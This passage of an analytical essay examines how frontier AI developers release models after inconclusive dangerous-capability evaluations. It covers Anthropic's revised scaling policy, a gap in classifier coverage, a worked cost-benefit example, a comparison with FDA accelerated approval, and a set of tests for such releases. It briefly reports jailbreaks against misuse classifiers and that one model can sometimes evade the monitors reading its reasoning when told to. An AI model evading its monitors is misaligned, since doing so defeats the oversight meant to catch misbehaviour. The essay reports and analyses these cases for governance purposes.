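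Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describe a further reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They report Anthropic's view that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Precautionary activation had avoided that problem at CBRN-3, where the safeguards were ready, but couldn't at CBRN-4, where they weren't.

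#### What a risk report must contain

Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months. It covers all of the company's public models, along with internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. For each kind of catastrophe, Anthropic has to describe:

- how the harm could come about, and what the models can do
- which safeguards it has in place and how well they work
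- how much risk remains, and whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold
- why the benefits justify that risk
- how its safeguards have changed since the previous report.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. An outside review is required only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the new threshold for automated research and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review.

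Anthropic no longer needs to settle whether a model has reached a threshold. In the February report, it said that its ASL-3 models "potentially" met the threshold for known weapons, then argued that its safeguards were good enough if they did. For known weapons, this is a reasonable way to handle an inconclusive evaluation, because the argument holds whether or not the models met the threshold.

#### ASL-3 as a standing plan

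Anthropic has promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. The provisional measure of May 2025 has become permanent, and the policy no longer provides a way for Opus 4 to return to ASL-2.

The consequences of reaching the next level have changed more. If a model reaches the equivalent of CBRN-4, Anthropic now plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to advise governments on detecting the threat. It recommends much stronger measures for the industry as a whole, including security that could withstand well-resourced attackers, but does not commit to adopting them alone. An inconclusive result on novel weapons would therefore no longer block a release, which removes the contradiction in the old scheme by weakening its requirements.

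Anthropic also raised the automated-research threshold, dropping AI R&D-4 and keeping only a threshold close to the old AI R&D-5. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, a model reaches this threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In August, an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a new test built from problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Anthropic would expect roughly 85% from a model that could replace the full staff. Mowshowitz also reports that substantial numbers of engineers had begun to say that AI might replace junior employees within months. The February survey had asked about this, and a yes would have triggered new duties under the old policy.

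Anthropic did not maintain ASL-3 perfectly either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap that the company disclosed in August. From May 2025 until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The public version of Anthropic's February report had listed exemptions for up to 10,000 users at a life-sciences company, for US government users with security clearances and for a few hundred others, but the contractors don't fit into any of those groups. The red-teaming described earlier could not have found this gap in the safeguards that justified releasing Opus 4, because it tested the classifiers where they were running.

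### What the critics made of it

Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first and became more positive as they studied it. They worried that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own promises without offering more transparency in return. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy had contained an escape clause for cases where competitors were less careful. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit what it would not do than to leave a promise in place that it would not fulfil. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection. Their main remaining complaint was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact.

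Mowshowitz was much harsher, arguing that a developer that only has to make a "strong argument", and judges that argument itself, can always satisfy itself if the release matters enough. The AI Safety Levels had been useful to outsiders because they constrained Anthropic, and Mowshowitz found nothing in version 3 that could stop a release. That is slightly overstated, because the Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant releases, and Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a model capable of automating AI research and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. But no test result blocks a release automatically, and few developers are likely to be that far ahead.

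After reading the August report, Mowshowitz withdrew part of the criticism and said it had been a mistake to be sceptical of the risk reports. Anthropic had disclosed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming, including the contractor gap, which no system card had revealed. But Anthropic did not disclose the gap until four months after closing it, and more than a year after using those classifiers to justify releasing Opus 4.

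## Sound conditional approval or early release

A developer with an inconclusive evaluation can release the model with ordinary safeguards, release it with stricter ones, or hold it back until it knows more. If the model might help someone build a biological weapon, releasing it with ordinary safeguards is hard to defend, and stricter ones are clearly better. It is much less obvious that releasing the model with stricter safeguards is better than waiting.

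### Why act before the evidence is complete

Treating a dangerous model as harmless may help someone kill thousands of people, while treating a harmless model as dangerous leads to pointless refusals for some biologists and higher computing costs for the developer. The first mistake is so much worse that a developer should accept many unnecessary activations of its safeguards to avoid missing one dangerous model.

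Biosecurity specialists have praised companies for reasoning this way. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran described OpenAI's decision to apply its High classification "without definitive evidence" as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need, and wanted other developers to copy it. Teran advises the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to prevent catastrophic attacks and accidents.

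Teran qualified this praise, writing that the real test would be how the protections performed in practice. He asked how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who wanted fewer restrictions, and how quickly it would catch a malicious user. At launch, OpenAI had published some evidence on jailbreaks, including attacks that outside testers found and it then patched, but it offered much less evidence on the other two questions. Teran therefore endorsed the decision to switch the safeguards on, but left open whether they were good enough to justify the release.

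Anthropic acted early both to have the ASL-3 protections ready in time and because it thought running them in practice would help it find unexpected problems. Later results partly support this. Anthropic's newest classifiers use a small fraction of the computing power the early ones needed, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since GPT-5.3-Codex. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, though OpenAI tends to build such sets from attacks that worked on older models, which makes the newest model look better by comparison.

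But this argument supports switching safeguards on early, which a developer can do without releasing a model it doesn't understand. It could put the new classifiers on a model it has already cleared, where a failure would do little damage. Anthropic did some of this when it ran its bug bounty on Sonnet 3.7 before launching Opus 4. The drawback is that users of a harmless model would get extra refusals for a while.

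The argument about delay is harder to answer, because a good laboratory trial usually produces results after the next model has arrived. Requiring certainty before release is too strict a standard in biology. If Anthropic had promised to release nothing until it had settled the question of CBRN-3, it might have released no leading model since May 2025, even if all of them were harmless.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI needed only 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion about Astra, so requiring a firm conclusion was not too demanding there. Developers also have options between immediate release and waiting for certainty, such as holding a model back for two months to run one particular test. A developer that says it can't wait should explain which test would settle the matter and how long it would take.

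### What a developer gains by leaving the question open

Critics of this practice worry that a developer that can always release a model by adding safeguards will stop trying to finish its tests. Inconclusive tests cost the developer sales while they delay a release, but after the release it pays only for the safeguards and is under less pressure to resolve the uncertainty. Further testing could let it remove some filters, but could also force it to admit that it had been selling a model with dangerous abilities, which could bring new duties.

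The biology cases fit this worry, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has settled the status of its 2025 models, and both carried the classification over to successor models.

Safeguards cost money, which gives a developer some reason to find out whether it needs them. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring of models during training and testing added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored. But the incentive is weak when the safeguards are cheap, as Anthropic's classifiers have become. It is also weak when the next model will need the same safeguards anyway, because the developer would save little by removing them from the old one.

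A separate complaint is that the word "precautionary" lets a company take credit for caution without saying that its model is dangerous. Even if the safeguards are the same either way, the label matters to people outside the company. A government deciding how closely to control DNA orders, or a rival with a similar model and weaker filters, would react differently to "this model can help a novice make a weapon" than to "we have chosen to be careful".

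The complaint has limits. A developer that announced a dangerous capability on weak evidence would also mislead people, and "we don't know" was an accurate description of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI will also sometimes admit that a model has a dangerous capability, as it did when it stated plainly that Astra had reached Critical, a more embarrassing finding than High. The complaint is much fairer when a company treats one model after another as dangerous for a year or more without ever saying whether it thinks they are.

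The last objection is that the same company estimates how dangerous its model is and how well its safeguards work, and it profits if both estimates favour release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

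These scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than it promises. Evidence from outside testers also had real influence in the cases described here, although the companies made the decisions. The UK's AI Security Institute found attacks that OpenAI had to fix, and Irregular published results that undercut OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex.

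### A worked example

Some invented numbers, in arbitrary units, show where precautionary activation wins and where it loses. Suppose that a developer can't tell whether its model is above a threshold, and that settling the question would take a few months. For that period:

- the chance that the model is above the threshold is 0.3
- if it is, releasing it with ordinary safeguards does 1,000 units of expected harm
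- if it isn't, releasing it does no serious harm
- people gain 40 units from having the model during those months
- the stricter safeguards cost 20 units in computing, staff time and wrongly refused requests.

| Choice | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | 40 − (0.3 × 1,000) | −260 |
| Release with safeguards that remove 90% of the risk | 40 − 20 − (0.3 × 1,000 × 0.10) | −10 |
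| Release with safeguards that remove 95% of the risk | 40 − 20 − (0.3 × 1,000 × 0.05) | +5 |
| Waiting | No benefit, cost or harm | 0 |

Stricter safeguards are better than ordinary release if they remove more than about 7% of the 300 units of risk, because their drawbacks amount to about that much. Nearly any serious set of safeguards would meet that threshold. To be better than waiting, they have to remove more than about 93% of the risk, because the release has a net benefit of 20 units before subtracting the risk, and the remaining risk must be smaller than that.

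A company will therefore always look responsible if it compares its release only with releasing the model without safeguards. Comparing it with holding the model back for a few months is a harder test, and the difference between 90% and 95% determines the result.

#### What the score of +5 hides

The score of +5 is an average of two very different outcomes. The release is worth 20 units if the model is below the threshold and 40 − 20 − 50 = −30 units if it is above. The average is positive only because the model is probably harmless. A developer that knew the model was dangerous should not release it with those safeguards.

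The more likely it is that the model is dangerous, the better the safeguards have to be:

| Chance that the model is above the threshold | Share of the risk that safeguards must remove to beat waiting |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80% |
| 30% | 93.3% |
| 60% | 96.7% |
| 100% | 98% |

This is a problem for the usual defence of the practice, which is that the safeguards would be adequate even if the model turned out to be dangerous. In the example, the safeguards would have to reach 98% for that to be true. A developer whose safeguards reach only 95% may still have a reasonable case for release, but that case, unlike the usual defence, depends on the 30% estimate being right.

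Claude Fable 5 was close to the bottom row for cybersecurity. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic had already judged Mythos 5, the version without Fable 5's safeguards, too great a cyber risk to release to the public. Releasing Fable 5 safely therefore depended almost entirely on its filters, which helps explain why one reported jailbreak caused such alarm.

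#### Small errors in the developer's favour

The example also shows why it matters that a single developer makes both estimates. Suppose the true figures are a 30% chance of danger and safeguards that remove 90% of the risk, so the release scores −10. The developer is a little optimistic about each and believes the figures are 10% and 95%, so it calculates a score of 40 − 20 − 5 = +15. Neither error would look unreasonable to an outsider, especially since nobody can measure these quantities well.

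Red-teaming results don't directly provide the missing percentage either, because a classifier that blocks 95% of harmful requests may remove much more or much less than 95% of the risk.

#### Who gains from finishing the tests

Suppose the developer has released the model with the 95% safeguards and is deciding whether to finish the evaluation. A conclusive result would let it remove the safeguards if the model is harmless, which would yield 40 units per period, or withdraw the model if it is dangerous, which would yield 0. With a 70% chance that the model is harmless, the average is 0.7 × 40 = 28 units per period, compared with 5 if the developer keeps the safeguards and doesn't finish the evaluation. Society would therefore gain an average of 23 units in every later period, not counting the cost of the test.

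The developer's own interest looks different, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Assume it receives all 40 units of benefit, pays the full cost of the safeguards and bears none of the harm. It now makes 20 units. With testing, the developer makes 40 if the model passes and nothing if it fails. Its average gain from testing is (0.7 × 20) − (0.3 × 20), or 8 units.

If the safeguards cost 2 units instead of 20, the developer makes 38 per period. It would save 2 if the test cleared the model and lose 38 if the test condemned it, so on average the developer would lose 10 by finishing the test. People as a whole would still gain 5 if it finished. Cheaper safeguards are good for almost everyone, but they can turn a weak incentive to finish the evaluation into a reason to avoid it.

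### Harm that a developer cannot undo

So far the example assumes that a developer can end the danger by withdrawing the model. That isn't true if someone steals the weights.

Suppose releasing the model raises the chance of theft by two percentage points, because the weights have to be stored on more machines and more people need access. Suppose also that a stolen copy of a dangerous model does another 1,000 units of harm. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.02 × 1,000, or 6 units, which lowers the score from +5 to −1. The safeguards against misuse would then have to remove about 95.3% of the risk for release to be better than waiting. A stolen copy might circulate for years, so 1,000 could easily be too low.

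The risk of theft counts against a release only to the extent that the release increases it. An unreleased model on the company's servers can also be stolen, and waiting does not fix poor security. This is one reason OpenAI tightened its internal controls on Astra immediately rather than simply postponing the launch.

Withdrawing a model also can't take back a plan that an attacker has already extracted from it. Waiting is much easier to reverse, since a developer that has held a model back for three months can still release it. A developer should therefore want its safeguards to exceed the break-even point by a comfortable margin, and should treat weak security as a reason to wait even when its filters are excellent.

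### How the United States approves drugs early

American drug regulators have faced a similar choice for decades. Under accelerated approval, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, probably predicts a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better.

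For a long time, the follow-up was weak. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports that companies often finished confirmatory trials late and sometimes never finished them. According to RAPS, Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay of the FDA told a conference that the agency could not reject a drug that met every other criterion just because its trial wasn't done.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a trial be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA explains how it plans to implement a critical process*. The FDA must also set the conditions for the study by the day it approves the drug. These can include a deadline for the final study plan, enrolment targets and other milestones, according to RAPS. If a company could not feasibly complete an adequate trial, the FDA would not consider accelerated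 approval.

The FDA has refused drugs under the new rules. Premier Research, a firm that runs clinical trials, describes one application the agency turned down because the confirmatory part of the trial had not started enrolling patients. The company behind tofersen, a treatment for a rare inherited form of motor neurone disease, had started its confirmatory trial in 2021, well before it applied for approval.

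If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the drug. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Can Apply Faster Drug Withdrawal Powers Without New Guidance* (2023) reports that the 2022 law lets it do so faster. According to The FDA Group, a consultancy, the agency must take public comments on a proposed withdrawal and publish its replies. The cancer drug Tazverik lost its approvals in June 2026 after its confirmatory trial raised a safety concern, according to IntuitionLabs.

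Precautionary activation allows early release but lacks most of the other features of sound conditional approval. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it promised to keep evaluating the model but named no particular study and set no deadline. The only consequence it mentioned was that it might relax the safeguards if the model proved harmless.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect. A confirmatory trial is less useful for an AI model because a newer one may replace it within months, whereas a drug stays the same during its trial. But the conditions should arguably be stricter for AI models than for drugs. A bad drug mainly harms patients who chose to take it, while a misused model harms people who never agreed to the risk.

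A trial was also possible in 2025, since researchers ran the eight-week laboratory study of novices that summer. Anthropic could have announced a similar trial at launch, set a date for it, and said what it would do in response to each result. The result might still have been ambiguous, but people would at least have known whether Anthropic had done what it said it would.

### Five tests for a precautionary release

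These arguments suggest five things to ask of any developer that releases a model after an inconclusive evaluation:

1. **Has it proved its safeguards at the higher level before release?** They should be good enough for a model that really is above the threshold, and cover theft as well as misuse.
2. **Has it ruled out the next level up?** Otherwise the stricter safeguards may also be too weak.
3. **Has it named the outstanding test and set a date for it?** An open-ended promise to keep evaluating gives nobody a way to tell when the developer has failed to do so.
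4. **Has it stated what will follow from each result?** That includes a bad result, and the case where the test is inconclusive again or the developer misses the date.
5. **Does someone independent make the decision?** Outside testing helps, but the person who can say no should not work for the company that profits from yes.

None of these was a legal requirement when the four models came out, and the companies did not claim to meet all of them.

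| Test | Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5.3-Codex | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards proven at the higher level | Mostly, though the classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic | Partly: tested against misuse, with little detail on security | Partly: no misalignment safeguards for internal use | Mostly: OpenAI delayed the release to build and test them |
| Next level ruled out | Yes | Implied by the High rating | Yes | There is no higher level |
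| Outstanding test named and dated | No | No | No | Not needed, since OpenAI had its answer before release |
| Stated consequence | Only for a good result | No | No | Yes: work stopped until it met the new rules |
| Independent decision | No | No | No | No |

Opus 4 does fairly well on the first two rows, which concern how safe the release was on release day. The entry for safeguards would have been a plain yes in May 2025, because Anthropic did not disclose the gap in its classifiers until August 2026.

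The release of GPT-5.3-Codex had one of the weaker results on these tests, though the model was probably the least dangerous of the four. The tests measure how well a developer handles its uncertainty, and a developer can handle it badly and still be right about the model. OpenAI later said that it had assessed its earlier models at High for cybersecurity rather than Critical, the next level up. This is easy to believe for GPT-5.3-Codex, which completed none of Irregular's long attack scenarios.

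Astra does best, largely because OpenAI did not release it while the evaluation was inconclusive. Its safeguards still don't get a full yes because, as OpenAI admits, when testers instruct Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it sometimes can. Those monitors are part of the protection against misbehaviour by the model.

None of the three models released while the question was open had a named and dated test. On this evidence, Anthropic and OpenAI provided real protection in return for early release but didn't make their releases conditional on anything, so "conditional approval" is too generous a description.

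None of the four models has a pass in the bottom row. The US government moved slightly closer to a role in these decisions in June 2026, after the first three releases but before Astra's. The Center for AI Safety reports that President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to hand over new models 30 days before general release. This request for early access falls far short of a power to refuse release. The order divides the testing among several national security bodies.

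### Competition as a reason not to wait

Developers often say that waiting is pointless if their rivals carry on. Anthropic argued in a June 2026 post, quoted in Quartz (2026), that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

This argument has some merit. In the worked example, waiting scores 0 because it prevents all the harm. But if a rival had already released an equally capable model without safeguards, an attacker could use that one. Holding back a safeguarded model would then prevent very little harm, and releasing it would score close to +20.

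The argument works only once the rival has released such a model. If five companies each go ahead because they expect the others to, they can start a race that none of them wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI are fairly careful on this point, since their policies allow weaker requirements only after a competitor has released something comparably dangerous. Even so, Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, they can lower everyone's standards together.

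Competition can also encourage good practice, because one company's example puts pressure on the rest. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

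The spread of precautionary activation is consistent with this account. OpenAI adopted it two months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind took a similar approach soon afterwards, though both may have been planning to anyway. If Anthropic did set the standard, that standard was incomplete, because none of its rivals added a deadline for finishing the tests.

Waiting may hurt developers less than they fear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when it announced in November 2026 that it would delay training its next model. This shows that a delay need not frighten shareholders, but one morning's trading is weak evidence. Investors may have cared more about other things in the announcement, or assumed that a model worth delaying must be very good.

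Outsiders doubt that companies will reliably take the time they need. After OpenAI paused some of its work in August, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

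### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had found its filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The decision had delayed some launches.

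This is separate from the delay that got most of the attention. Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. In another case, Anthropic had limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

The pause on releases answers one of the main objections to precautionary activation, that a developer could always ship by adding safeguards. Anthropic decided that its existing safeguards weren't good enough, which put it below the break-even point in the worked example, and didn't ship. Three months earlier, Axios had reported Anthropic's position that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. The two positions are compatible, because stronger models need stronger filters, but they show how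 quickly a judgement that safeguards are sufficient can go out of date.

The pause ends when the classifiers improve, whether or not anyone has found out how dangerous the models are. Anthropic has not said publicly how good the classifiers must become, and it will decide for itself when they are good enough. An outsider therefore could not tell whether the pause ended because the classifiers had passed a demanding test or because a rival had launched something impressive.

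Amodei's proposals for legislation would deal with some of this. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that they include mandatory testing by government agencies or government-licensed organisations. They would also block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Johnson adds that Amodei suggested letting a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted, which would put the decision outside the company for the first time.

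Such a law would still need a rule for models whose evaluations are inconclusive. If it blocked only models that had been shown to reach a threshold, it would not have blocked Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent. For now, Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. These organizations can see far more of the evidence than outside testers could in 2025, but Anthropic still decides when to resume its releases.
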